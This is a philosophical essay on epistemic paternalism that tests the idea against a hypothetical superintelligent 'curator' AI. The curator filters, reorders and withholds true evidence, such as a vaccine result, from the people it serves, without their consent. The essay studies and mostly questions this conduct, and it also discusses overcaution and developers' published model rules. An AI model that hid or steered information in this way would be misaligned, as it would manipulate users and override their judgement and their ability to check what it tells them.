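# Epistemic Paternalism by a Superintelligence

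## What epistemic paternalism is

Epistemic paternalism is the practice of interfering with people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. A person's epistemic good is whatever makes her better off as a knower, such as true belief, knowledge, justification or understanding. Ordinary paternalism aims at people's welfare more broadly, as when the law makes drivers wear seat belts for their own safety. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the debate about epistemic paternalism with a 1991 paper, "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society". His main example was a judge in an American courtroom.

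A judge may keep relevant evidence from the jury. Judges often exclude hearsay (a witness's report of what somebody else said out of court), the defendant's past convictions, and guilty pleas that the defendant later withdrew. All of this may be true and relevant, but jurors are apt to give it too much weight. *Rule 403* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, lets a court exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as "misleading the jury" substantially outweighs what the evidence helps to prove. Goldman took rules of this sort to protect jurors from "their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, contrast these rules, under which a judge withholds truths, with laws against false advertising, which keep falsehoods from an audience.

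The protection is incomplete, because prosecutors may still use some past convictions to attack the credibility of a defendant who testifies. A conviction that is inadmissible as evidence of guilt can therefore be admitted as evidence of dishonesty. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) proposes a modest change to this practice.

The judge who withholds evidence breaks a norm that Goldman formulated and then argued against. Under this norm, when one person is about to form a belief on some question and another controls the evidence, the second should, from a purely epistemic point of view, supply all the relevant evidence she can with negligible effort or expense. The norm is attractive because it extends to two people a rule that most philosophers accept for one, that a person should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has and get more when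 doing so takes almost no effort or expense.

It also has a long history in law. According to Ehrenberg's *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the exclusion of hearsay in 1827 and wanted courts to admit nearly all relevant evidence, with suitable instructions to the jury. Ehrenberg says many of Bentham's critics fault him only for overlooking the biases of real jurors, and grant that an ideal jury should see everything. Their case for filtering evidence therefore rests entirely on a judgement about the audience. Ehrenberg defends exclusion on other grounds.

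### Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions

Goldman had an example and a name. The general definition that most later writers start from comes from Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a book-length defence of the practice, which argues that people are prone to bias and also too confident in their own reasoning to accept help with it. On his account a practice is epistemically paternalistic when it meets three conditions:

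1. Interference: it interferes with someone's freedom to access, collect and evaluate information in whatever way she sees fit.
2. Non-consultation: the interferer does not consult her about it.
3. Improvement: the interferer's purpose is to make her epistemically better off.

The last condition concerns the aim, not the result. As Croce points out in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, an attempt that fails to improve anybody's beliefs may be unjustified, but it is still epistemic paternalism. The person affected doesn't have to object, either. One of Croce's examples is a health department that makes clinicians use statistical prediction models so that they do not overrate their own diagnostic skill. Some of those clinicians might welcome the models, but the policy is still paternalistic because the department acts regardless of what they think.

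Some philosophers, including Croce, use the name for the thesis that such interference is sometimes justified. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, urge readers to keep description separate from advocacy. That is sound advice here, because if the name covers only the practice, calling something epistemic paternalism neither praises nor condemns it.

### Jackson's four definitions

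In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson starts with a narrow definition of epistemic paternalism and changes it each time a case doesn't fit.

Drawing on Goldman and the philosopher Kirk Lougheed, Jackson first defines epistemic paternalism as withholding evidence from someone, without her consent, to make it more likely that she believes truths or avoids errors. The final clause assumes veritism, the view that only true belief and the avoidance of error have final epistemic value, which many philosophers reject. The clause also leaves out interfering to give someone better reasons for a true belief she already holds, which seems to be the same kind of act. Jackson's second definition therefore replaces the clause about truth with "for their own epistemic good" and takes no side on what that good is.

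This definition still makes withholding evidence the only means of epistemic paternalism. But Jackson also counts it as epistemic paternalism when someone tells a friend how a film ends after she has asked not to know. He gives her a true belief against her wishes without withholding anything. The third definition is therefore about interfering with someone's inquiry, which includes both gathering evidence and forming beliefs.

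By this point Jackson's wording almost matches Ahlstrom-Vij's, except that it requires a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation. Jackson gives a case in which a man asks a woman whether she would mind some interference with her inquiry, hears that she would, and interferes anyway. He consulted her but still treated her paternalistically. This objection to Ahlstrom-Vij may be weaker than it first appears, since Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, reads his condition as covering people whom the interferer asks and then ignores. Consent is still the clearer test, because it is much easier to establish whether someone agreed than whether an interferer who considered her objection and overruled it really listened.

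With this change, Goldman's central example, the judge, may no longer be a clear case of epistemic paternalism. Bernal and Axtell compare jurors to scientists who run blinded experiments, because both take on a role and, in doing so, agree that some information will stay hidden from them. One can reply that courts summon jurors and that nobody asks them about any particular exclusion. Whether the example still counts depends partly on what exactly a person must consent to, which Jackson leaves open.

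The following case motivates the fourth definition. A philosopher writes a book about the mind, a professor assigns it, and the students learn a great deal and change their views. The philosopher has changed the course of their inquiry for the better without their consent, but writing a book is hardly paternalistic.

Jackson's first repair is to require that the interference be intentional, since everyone constantly fails to share information with almost everyone else. This doesn't quite exclude the author, who did mean to improve her readers. Nor is she excluded because she had no particular readers in mind, since a government that walls off a dangerous part of a mountain hike acts paternalistically without thinking of any particular hiker. A better reason to exclude her is that the relevant consent is consent to reading. A student who finds the book in the library and opens it has given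 that consent, whether or not she would have agreed to its being there.

A talkative neighbour who tells people more about his day than they want to know also interferes a little, but calling him a paternalist seems silly, so Jackson adds that the interference must be significant. On this fourth definition, epistemic paternalism is intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Jackson calls something close to this promising and admits that "significant" and "consent" both need more work. It is the best definition available, and its vagueness is at least appropriate, because the hard cases depend on how much interference there was and what people agreed to.

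### Ways of interfering, and kinds of case

The standard method of epistemic paternalism is withholding information, which can also happen outside a courtroom. In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) imagines a library visitor who overhears a novice looking for books on the Vietnam War. He knows the subject, spots one unreliable book on the shelf, and hides it in his bag until she has gone. Epistemic paternalism can also take the form of unwanted disclosure. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock discusses a doctor who tells a patient about a condition that she has asked not to hear about.

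An interferer can also change the order in which people receive information without changing the information itself. Order often affects what people conclude, and Jackson cites research suggesting that patients choose better between treatments when the most important information comes first. The interferer can also change how people weigh the information they have. Jackson's example is a teacher who presents two philosophical theories and emphasizes the virtue of simplicity but never mentions explanatory power. Most of the students will then pick the simpler theory.

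Deception and coercion are harsher methods. A physics teacher may tell students that Newtonian mechanics is a complete account of the laws of motion, because the falsehood makes quantum mechanics easier to learn later. Bullock shows how coercion could work indirectly, even though nobody can believe something just because a gunman orders it. Suppose, for instance, that a man threatens to kill someone unless she comes to believe that the prime minister is a clone. The threat gives her a strong motive to study his literature, or to swallow a pill that would induce the belief. This belief is absurd, but a threat could push someone towards a true one in the same way.

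A person can withhold information, disclose it, order it or change its emphasis without saying anything false or threatening anyone. Someone who chose only which true things to show people, and how, could change their beliefs a great deal.

All of these methods are also used outside epistemic paternalism. Bullock mentions health messages that describe the raised risk of cancer for people who skip self-examination, rather than the lowered risk for people who do it. This wording is thought to get more people to examine themselves. It shapes their inquiry for the sake of their health, so it is ordinary paternalism. Such an act is epistemic paternalism only if its purpose is to improve people as knowers.

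Bullock draws three further distinctions. Interference is soft when its target is judged incapable of making decisions about her own inquiry, as with a child at school, and hard when the target's decisions merit respect. It is direct when its target is also the one who benefits, and indirect when others benefit. For example, a tutor interferes indirectly by falsely warning one student of a surprise exam so that her better preparation will help her classmates. Interference is unmixed when the interferer's only motive is epistemic improvement, and mixed when there are other motives too.

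By these standards, Goldman's judge is an impure example. The paternalism is hard, because the jurors are competent adults, but the motive is mixed, because the judge wants justice as well as jurors with accurate beliefs. Jackson suspects that the judge mainly wants justice. If he came to think that false beliefs would lead the jury to free the innocent and convict the guilty, he would probably not interfere in the same way. Pritchard (2013) follows Goldman in adding, in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, that the main beneficiaries are the defendants, which makes the case closer to indirect paternalism.

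Purely epistemic motives are rare. Jackson's best candidates are teachers who want students to understand something abstract, such as a debate in metaphysics, for no further reason. A definition that required purely epistemic motives would cover almost nothing, and Ahlstrom-Vij's improvement condition sensibly does not require them. Bullock, who doubts that epistemic gains alone can justify interference, concentrates on hard and direct cases, which are also the ones that matter most for what follows.

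### The curator

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Imagine that one such system, the curator, supplies most of what people read and hear. It answers their questions, summarises research, selects their news, and controls which discoveries and arguments reach them. It filters this material for the epistemic good of its audience, who are competent adults and have not agreed to the filtering. Suppose it finds that a true but easily misread result about a vaccine would mislead many readers about its safety. The curator leaves the result out, and the public's beliefs about the vaccine become more accurate.

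Epistemic paternalism by a superintelligence would differ from what present systems do only in degree, at least in its mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the human mind, describes a move from search engines, which gave users a range of sources to compare, to conversational systems that gather and filter information and present a single synthesis. The paper warns that users still feel they understand but can no longer check where an answer came from. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) already lists paternalism among the unsolved tensions in designing such systems, and gives the example of a user who sincerely wants to explore the idea that the Earth is flat.

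The curator differs from the judge mainly in reach. According to Joly Chock and Matheson, Goldman held that the results of controlling communication depend on the controller, the speakers who want to be heard, the criterion for choosing among them, the audience, and whether other channels cover the same topic. The judge controls what a small group hears about one case, and the jurors can look up whatever they like after the trial. The curator controls what nearly everyone hears about nearly everything, with few other channels remaining. Simpson takes it as settled that epistemic paternalism is justified in narrow settings like trials, but regards its extension to society at large as an open question. Bernal and Axtell note that Goldman also qualified his defence, citing the power of the controlling agent, the scope of its control and the rights of citizens.

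This report makes two assumptions about the curator, neither of which is safe to make about a real system. The first is that it is benevolent: it filters information to make people better knowers, and has no hidden interest in their votes or money. The second is that it is usually right, both about the world and about what a given piece of information would lead people to believe. The *Principle of epistemic deference*, as an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum presents it, holds that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true. But people can choose whether to defer, whereas the curator filters the information they would have used to form their own view. Its accuracy therefore does not by itself give it permission to filter.

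Critics of information control usually start with the risk of abuse, and they have good reason to. Simpson borrows film logic to express the worry that if someone builds an apparatus of censorship, the people who want to misuse it will come. The other standard worry is error. Both worries matter, but setting them aside for the sake of argument lets us ask whether anything is still wrong when the filter works as intended, the motives are good and people end up believing more truths than they otherwise would. Goldman's own comparison suggests that something might be, since he likened the rules that protect adult jurors to the precautions parents take with small children. When a whole public is in the jurors' place, the question is whether a curator can give people better beliefs only by treating them as unfit to reason, and whether the better beliefs would justify treating them that way.

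## When selecting information becomes paternalism

Every answer leaves out most of what could be said. An encyclopaedia entry on measles omits most of what doctors know, and a good teacher will probably omit even more. If omitting information were enough to make an answer paternalistic, everyone who answers questions, including the curator, would be a paternalist. Critics of the curator therefore need a way to tell which omissions interfere with people's inquiry.

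### Which omissions interfere

Jackson treats interference as a matter of degree. The talkative neighbour is at the mild end, close to someone who hands a friend a pamphlet. Sharing some facts and purposefully leaving others out is more serious, and counts as epistemic manipulation. Lies, brainwashing and threats are at the far end. But anyone who summarises anything also shares some facts and purposefully leaves others out. The manipulative cases are worse because of the purpose behind the choice, as when a teacher picks which arguments to present so that the class will adopt a particular view.

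The mild cases are mild partly because of circumstances that the curator would change. The neighbour's listener can go indoors. If the curator added an unrequested fact to every answer, its readers couldn't avoid it, and the extra facts would use up attention they might have spent elsewhere. The student who opens the philosopher's book in the library knows that it is one-sided and that the library also stocks the philosopher's opponents. If the library held only that book, her opening it would be much weaker evidence of what she had agreed to. Someone who asks the curator about a vaccine agrees to a short answer, but not to one meant to keep her away from a particular conclusion, and she may not know that she is getting one.

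The debate about science communication offers a more definite standard. Suppose research in some field supports two broad findings but is too technical for most people to read. The researchers want the public to accept a further claim, which is true, so they publicise only the finding that leads people to it. They have interfered with the public's inquiry in much the way a judge interferes with a jury's. To avoid this, they would have to give a representative summary of the evidence, so that people could make up their own minds about whatever questions interest them. They needn't mention both findings every time, but the other one must be reasonably easy to find. By this standard, someone who summarises a study and skips the technical details hasn't interfered with anyone's inquiry.

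The researchers might report the inconvenient finding, but only in footnote 38. Whether this is paternalistic depends partly on the readers, since specialists read footnotes and most other people don't. It also depends on why the finding is there. Authors often put a result in a note because it concerns a side issue, which is different from putting it there to make the main text more persuasive. Even a badly placed footnote has the advantage of being the same for everyone who opens the report, so a single diligent journalist can find it and tell the rest.

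These cases suggest that an omission is interference when two conditions are both met. Someone leaves information out to keep people from reaching a conclusion, and those people can't easily recover it by asking or looking elsewhere. A librarian who loses a document makes it hard to recover, but she isn't interfering, because she wasn't trying to keep readers from a conclusion. A barrister who leaves out the other side's best argument is trying to do that, but opposing counsel will soon present the argument.

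### When one system writes every summary

When many researchers summarise the same field, one may include what another leaves out. If twenty writers independently summarise the evidence on a question, and each has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning an awkward result, someone who reads all twenty summaries has about an 88% chance of seeing that result at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if one system writes all twenty by the same rule, and the rule excludes the result, then none of the summaries will mention it and reading more of them won't help the reader find it.

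So the curator's output has to be representative as a whole. Judging it one answer at a time makes little sense, because each answer might respond fairly to its question, with an omission too small to count as significant, while the answers together keep a result out of public knowledge.

Looking elsewhere also becomes harder. A reader who suspects that an answer is incomplete can ask the curator what it left out, but the curator also chooses what goes into that reply, and she will only ask if something has made her suspicious. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes systems that tailor information to each user and may decide that some of it is too complex, distressing or irrelevant for them. When answers are personalised, no two readers have the same document, so one reader can't point others to a passage they missed. The paper also discusses hypothetical AI "archivists"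 that keep reorganising stores of knowledge and so influence which parts people can find later.

The same paper proposes that a system show, on request, how it reached a conclusion, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and when that conclusion would no longer hold. It also proposes that libraries and universities maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections vetted by people rather than machines. These measures would help more than a promise of balance because they let somebody check the system. But how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque, so a model's account of its own weighing may be plausible but inaccurate. The paper also cites research suggesting that people who get complex explanations may ignore them, or trust the system too much because it gave an explanation.

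Most people would never visit an archive of everything the curator had left out, but they wouldn't need to if those who did could tell them what it contained. The archive does little good if that news reaches people only through the curator. A single curator can meet the standard of a representative summary only if people can examine the evidence and report on it to the public through channels the curator doesn't control. With those channels in place, the curator would no longer control nearly all the information people receive.

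### Does something have to come first?

A curator has to leave things out for lack of space and put the rest in some order. Jackson, who finds most epistemic paternalism hard to justify morally, sees a possible exception here. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler developed the idea of a nudge, a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to choose what is good for them. Students in a cafeteria, for instance, tend to take food at eye level. Something has to be at eye level, so the cafeteria might as well put the healthier food there. Similarly, some piece of information has to come first, and the order affects what people conclude, so a speaker might as well choose the order that is epistemically best for the audience. Perhaps nobody could object to this kind of epistemic nudge.

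The argument shows only that the curator must use some order, not that it must use any particular one. The curator could put a vaccine's side effects before its benefits for half of its readers and after them for the other half, or let readers sort the material themselves. Each reader would still see something first, but the order wouldn't push the public as a whole toward one view. If the curator gives everyone the same order, it needs a reason for choosing that order beyond having to put something first.

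Clarity is often a better reason for choosing an order. An explanation of how scientists test vaccines should come before the results of the tests, because the results make little sense without it. A human author who picks the clearest order usually can't tell what each reader will conclude from it, but the curator would know, for nearly every reader, which order leads to confidence in the vaccine and which leads to doubt. It can foresee a result without aiming at it. One test is whether it would keep the same order if it predicted the opposite result. If it explains the tests first even when this makes readers warier of a vaccine it considers safe, the order serves their understanding. If it rearranges the material until they reach the right view, it is steering them, even though it has hidden nothing.

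Nudges are also acceptable only while people can easily reach the alternatives. A student who wants the cake can still bend down for it, but almost no one will find a study on the four-hundredth page of results. The harder information is to reach, the closer ranking it low comes to withholding it.

Blocking a search is a clear case of paternalism. Suppose a woman has heard about the easily misread vaccine result and asks for it by name, and the curator refuses to show it to her. A curator that omits the result from a general answer about vaccines can at least reply that it had to leave something out. In her case, space is not limited and the curator knows what she wants because she told it, so it could simply have shown her the result.

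### Four reasons for withholding one finding

Even clear interference may not be paternalism, because paternalism depends on the motive. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a bird virus could spread between people after a few genetic changes, and writes a report listing the changes. The curator keeps the report from the public.

The curator might withhold the report because it expects most readers to wrongly conclude that a pandemic is coming, or that an earlier outbreak started in a laboratory. Withholding the report to keep their beliefs about the virus from becoming less accurate is epistemic paternalism. The curator might instead expect readers to understand the report well enough but lose sleep worrying about it. Withholding it to protect their welfare is ordinary paternalism that works through information.

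The curator might instead fear that one reader in ten million would make the virus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Withholding the list to protect possible victims isn't paternalism of any kind, because it isn't meant to benefit the person denied the information. It also doesn't imply a low opinion of anybody's reasoning, since the dangerous reader is the one who understands the report perfectly.

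A less admirable possibility is that an earlier version of the curator helped plan the experiment, and the company that runs the curator doesn't want its customers to know. The assumption that the curator is benevolent rules this out here, but it could happen with a real product.

These reasons don't all justify withholding the same thing. The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold the list of genetic changes, but hardly the news of the discovery. The danger of misunderstanding is more a reason to withhold the news than the list, which few people other than virologists would try to read. Concern for people's sleep is a reason to withhold information only from anxious people, and the company's embarrassment is a reason to withhold only the paragraph about the company. What a curator withholds, and from whom, is therefore some evidence of why it does so. For example, nobody should believe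 a curator that claims to fear terrorists but suppresses the headlines and leaves the list in a technical journal.

People who interfere usually have both epistemic and practical reasons, as the judge does, and Jackson finds practical motives in most of Goldman's other examples. Health classes deny drug pushers equal time in order to keep children off drugs. Regulators fight deceptive advertising largely because it affects what people buy. Since purely epistemic motives are rare, a usable definition has to allow mixed ones, but then it is hard to say what is distinctively epistemic about the practice. Jackson mentions some possible answers without settling on one. Perhaps the epistemic reason has to outweigh the others, or perhaps it has to be enough, on its own, to make the person interfere.

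Testing whether a reason is sufficient on its own is easier than weighing it, because one can imagine the other reasons away. If the curator would withhold the report even if nobody would misuse it, be distressed by it or think less of the company, then the epistemic motive is sufficient. If every reader reasoned flawlessly, that motive would disappear, but the danger of misuse would be at least as great.

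### Filters that people set for themselves

A man who hasn't watched last night's match may ask an assistant to hide the score. The assistant deliberately withholds evidence from him, but this isn't paternalistic because he has consented. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* mentions a more ambitious version, the "attention guardian", which would screen out irrelevant advertisements and clickbait so that people have more time to think.

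Consent of this kind doesn't cover everything a curator might exclude. Suppose a woman asks for a filter against clickbait, and the curator removes the vaccine result because it has an alarming headline. She agreed to the filter, but hardly to losing that result. The more general her instruction, the weaker the evidence that she agreed to any particular exclusion, and an instruction to show her whatever is best for her would be almost no evidence at all. A reasonable minimum is that people can find out what sort of thing a filter removes and can switch it off. The football fan knows exactly what he is missing and can look it up whenever he likes. Even a correct prediction that the woman would have agreed if asked isn't enough.

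People could also choose between whole systems. The paper suggests a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which some users would pick an AI that challenges them and others one that simply answers their questions. Clear labels and independent tests would help them choose. Choosing a system would be more meaningful consent than ticking a box. But this requires competing systems, and a curator that supplies most of what people read and hear has few competitors.

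### What developers' rules allow

Two leading AI companies publish rules that bear on what their models may withhold. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the 29 October 2026 version of the company's rules, the Model Spec, which is arranged around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

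The new version also mentions paternalism by name. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would replace the person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email they might later regret, the model may point this out, but it may not act as if they had already changed their mind. OpenAI wrote this about what people want rather than what they believe, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs. The curator may correctly predict that a careful reader would end up dismissing the vaccine result, but the reader hasn't dismissed it yet. In the email case, the model also adds a consideration without removing any.

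OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post from February 2025, introduced an earlier version of the spec, in which OpenAI wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a sentence on omissions from the same version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." That is a strict view, since a user can at least see a refusal and know to look elsewhere.

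Most of OpenAI's firm restrictions protect third parties. In the same post, OpenAI welcomed controversial ideas but banned violations of privacy and detailed instructions for building bombs. The *Model Spec* (2025) also contains "red-line principles", under which nobody should use the models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the current version. None of these restrictions depends on how well the person asking can reason.

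The first Model Spec, from 2024, grouped rules about self-harm with rules about weapons under the heading of information hazards. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, proposes separate rules for information that enables catastrophes and for information that enables or encourages self-harm. The division also matters for paternalism, because withholding a method of suicide protects the person who asks for it, which makes it ordinary paternalism. It may well be justified, especially since a model often can't tell whether it is talking to a child or to someone in a crisis. But it isn't epistemic paternalism, because the fear is about what the person might do, not about whether they might come to believe something false.

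Many other rules are only defaults. Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override the principles OpenAI places at the user level. A default that a user can see and switch off resembles a filter she has set for herself, although somebody else chose the initial setting. Her control is limited because OpenAI, at the platform level, can change the other rules, as Mowshowitz observed of the 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

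Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mainly for its Claude models to read. Under this document, Claude shares relevant information by default, but three things can outweigh that default: a hazard to third parties, legitimate business reasons of the company that deploys Claude, and the information not being useful enough to include. None of these is paternalistic, but the business reasons are a form of self-interest, even if the interest is that of Anthropic's client, as when a shop doesn't want its assistant to discuss a rival's prices.

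It is less clear how far Anthropic's own interests count. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany finds that the constitution generally puts the company's interests above those of users and operators. That may be too strong, because Anthropic tells Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. Still, the exception is wide, since a lot of true information could damage a company's reputation.

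Anthropic also tries to discourage condescension. It warns Claude against needless caveats and unsolicited lectures. hugobowne's summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic considers the risk of too much caution just as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty.

The document comes closest to epistemic paternalism in its rule about opinions. By default, Claude gives balanced information on divisive political questions and doesn't volunteer its own view. A well-informed system's conclusion is some evidence about the question, and Anthropic wants Claude to withhold this evidence partly so that people will think for themselves. Anthropic also wants people of every political persuasion to find Claude fair, and it worries that one system talking to millions could make their views more alike. The interference is slight while people can easily find other opinions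 and other models. But a curator that followed the same rule would withhold the best available opinion from people who had few others to consult.

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always behave as these documents prescribe. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

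Rules of this kind leave open how hard a system should push people towards better thinking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* identifies how much cognitive "friction" is good for people as part of the tension with paternalism. A system that asks a student what she thinks of her essay's structure, instead of offering to write the essay, keeps no facts from her but makes her work harder for her own epistemic good. The paper would have the system do this if she wants it to, so the friction is her choice.

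The paper also suggests a minimum standard that users couldn't negotiate away. Every system would refuse to produce content that incites violence or poses a clear and immediate risk to public health. The rule about violence protects third parties, but the rule about public health is harder to classify. During an epidemic, the curator might withhold the vaccine result because people who misread it would skip the vaccine and infect others. It would then be acting to protect third parties, which isn't paternalism by Jackson's definition. But unlike a ban on bomb instructions, the policy makes sense only if readers would misinterpret the evidence.

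## How withholding evidence can improve beliefs

The usual reason for withholding evidence from people is that they would misinterpret it. Ahlstrom-Vij bases his defence of epistemic paternalism on this reason, and adds that people rarely notice when they need help. But a superintelligence that knew the answer to a question could make someone's belief about it more accurate by hiding evidence, even if she would have interpreted that evidence correctly.

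### Bias and overconfidence

The argument of Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book runs roughly as follows:

1. People are prone to cognitive bias, so they make systematic mistakes in reasoning.
2. They also overestimate how well they reason, including how well they avoid those mistakes.
3. Each person will therefore see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids, but will tend not to see why she should do so herself.
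4. So others are sometimes justified in interfering with her inquiry, without her consent, for her own epistemic good.

The second premise makes this an argument for paternalism. Someone who knows she is short-sighted buys glasses, and nobody has to force them on her. If people knew when their reasoning was biased, offering them help would be enough.

Much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from studies of experts. *Esoteric Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2019) reviews research on statistical prediction rules, which are fixed formulas that turn a few facts about a case, such as a patient's test results, into a judgement. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues reported in 2002 that nearly 100 studies in the social sciences had compared these rules with expert judgement. In virtually every study the rule did at least as well as the experts, and in some it did much better.

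Experts who have a prediction rule keep overriding it, and sometimes they should. A rule may be very good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But people see far more of these exceptions than there are. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes found in 2005 that this was because people were overconfident in their ability to tell when the rule would go wrong.

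A simpler experiment shows the same pattern. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and people have to predict the next flash. Anyone who always predicts green will be right 75% of the time, but people typically predict green on about three-quarters of the trials and red on the others. If their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats in similar experiments always choose the likelier option, and do better. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks people do worse because they overestimate their ability to get every case right. That is plausible, though some of them may be looking for a pattern, which would be sensible if there were one.

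People are also overconfident about their own resistance to bias. Emily Pronin and colleagues reported in 2002 that people consider themselves less susceptible to bias than others, a finding now known as the bias blind spot. Only some of them can be right. Pronin later wrote that people recognise bias in human judgement, and even overestimate it, "except when that bias is their own".

According to Elga's *On overrating oneself... And knowing it* (2005), people who learn that most self-assessments are too high should lower their opinion of themselves, but they don't. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that rewards for accuracy and appeals to try harder also usually fail to reduce overconfidence. A demanding kind of feedback does reduce it somewhat. People make a series of judgements and estimate how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They then study graphs of how well it actually did, and answer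 questions to show that they understand them. Ahlstrom-Vij considers this impractical outside the laboratory, partly because hardly anyone has a record of their past judgements.

The curator could keep such a record and show a doctor every diagnosis she had been sure of, along with what the patient turned out to have. This would remove one of the practical obstacles to the feedback that works. An overconfident doctor might not ask for the record, but offering it would still be milder than hiding evidence from her.

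Most of this research also supports a different kind of interference from the curator's. A doctor who overrides a good formula has trusted her own judgement too much, and the remedy is to make her use the formula while still letting her read the whole file. To justify withholding part of the file, one has to show that doctors give that part too much weight. Fratantonio notes in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* that the rule against character evidence in court rests on a claim of this kind about jurors. Evidence that people are generally overconfident makes such a claim more credible but doesn't establish it.

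People also usually reason with others. Ambardekar's *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* responds to a related argument by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who used psychological findings to question whether reflecting on one's beliefs makes them more reliable. Ambardekar replies that the findings concern people reflecting alone, and that Kornblith neglects reflection with others. This reply also applies to the case for the curator. If people readily notice bias in everyone but themselves, they are well placed to correct one another, provided they have the evidence to do it with, and a filter that keeps the same report from everyone denies them that evidence.

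### Conditions on interference

Making people's beliefs more accurate isn't enough to justify withholding evidence from them. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore places two conditions on justified interference, which he calls the burden-of-proof condition and the alignment condition.

The burden of proof falls on the interferer. Bullock, citing Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, says the interferer must have good reason to think that the interference will make the person epistemically better off. A good motive isn't enough. In Bullock's example, a man believes that a malevolent force makes people believe the opposite of whatever he tells them, so he tells them that smoking is harmless in order to make them believe it is dangerous. He is trying to improve their beliefs, but he has no good reason to expect that he will.

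The alignment condition requires all other relevant considerations, such as justice, health and liberty, to either favour the interference or be neutral. A judge who excludes evidence of a past conviction can meet this condition, since fairness to the defendant also favours exclusion. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects weighing the epistemic benefits against other drawbacks as a general test, because it is often unclear how to compare them.

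Bullock argues that the alignment condition is too strict. In one of her cases, Daphne knows that any child of hers may have up to a one-in-four chance of Tay-Sachs, a severe inherited disease. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides she doesn't want the result. The result rules the disease out, but Daphne spends her pregnancy preparing for the worst. Telling her would violate her reproductive autonomy, which is a reason against telling her, so the alignment condition forbids it. But Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm.

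One can disagree about Daphne, who did ask not to know, and still accept Bullock's more general objection. Bullock points out that a competent adult's claim to decide whether others may interfere is always a reason against interfering. If that claim counts, Ahlstrom-Vij's condition is never met for such a person. If benefits can outweigh the claim, someone has to do the weighing that the condition was supposed to avoid. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that an interference might fail his condition and still be justified on balance, but he regards such cases as unusual, whereas Bullock's objection implies that they are normal.

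Ahlstrom-Vij himself hesitates over a case that closely resembles the curator. In a passage that Bullock quotes, he imagines a government that has complete control over news media and schools and could remove "any misleading or biasing information" from public view. He accepts that this might do "epistemic wonders for the citizenry", but says there might be very strong independent reasons to hesitate about giving a government so much control. Under his alignment condition, even one such reason would make the filter unjustified, however accurate people's beliefs became.

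The most obvious reasons against withholding evidence are the risks of abuse and error. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, turns these into a puzzle about misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. There is some reason to remove misinformation, but only governments and very large companies can remove enough of it to matter, and Aird argues that they shouldn't be given the job because they are badly placed to act reliably in people's epistemic interests. Aird takes the benefits of removal to be real, citing a study in which the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. That result is only indirect evidence about what people believed, since it concerns what they shared.

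The curator is, by stipulation, benevolent and usually right, so Aird's premise about bad placement is false of it. Ahlstrom-Vij's hesitation should therefore disappear if it was only about governments that lie or make mistakes, but it should remain if it also rested on something like Bullock's idea that people have a claim to decide for themselves.

### One report, three readers

So far the case for withholding evidence has relied on people's mistakes. Fratantonio distinguishes two ways evidence can lead someone to a false belief. The person may make an "evidential mistake", for example by misjudging what the evidence supports. Or the evidence may be misleading, so that the person reaches a false conclusion despite weighing it correctly.

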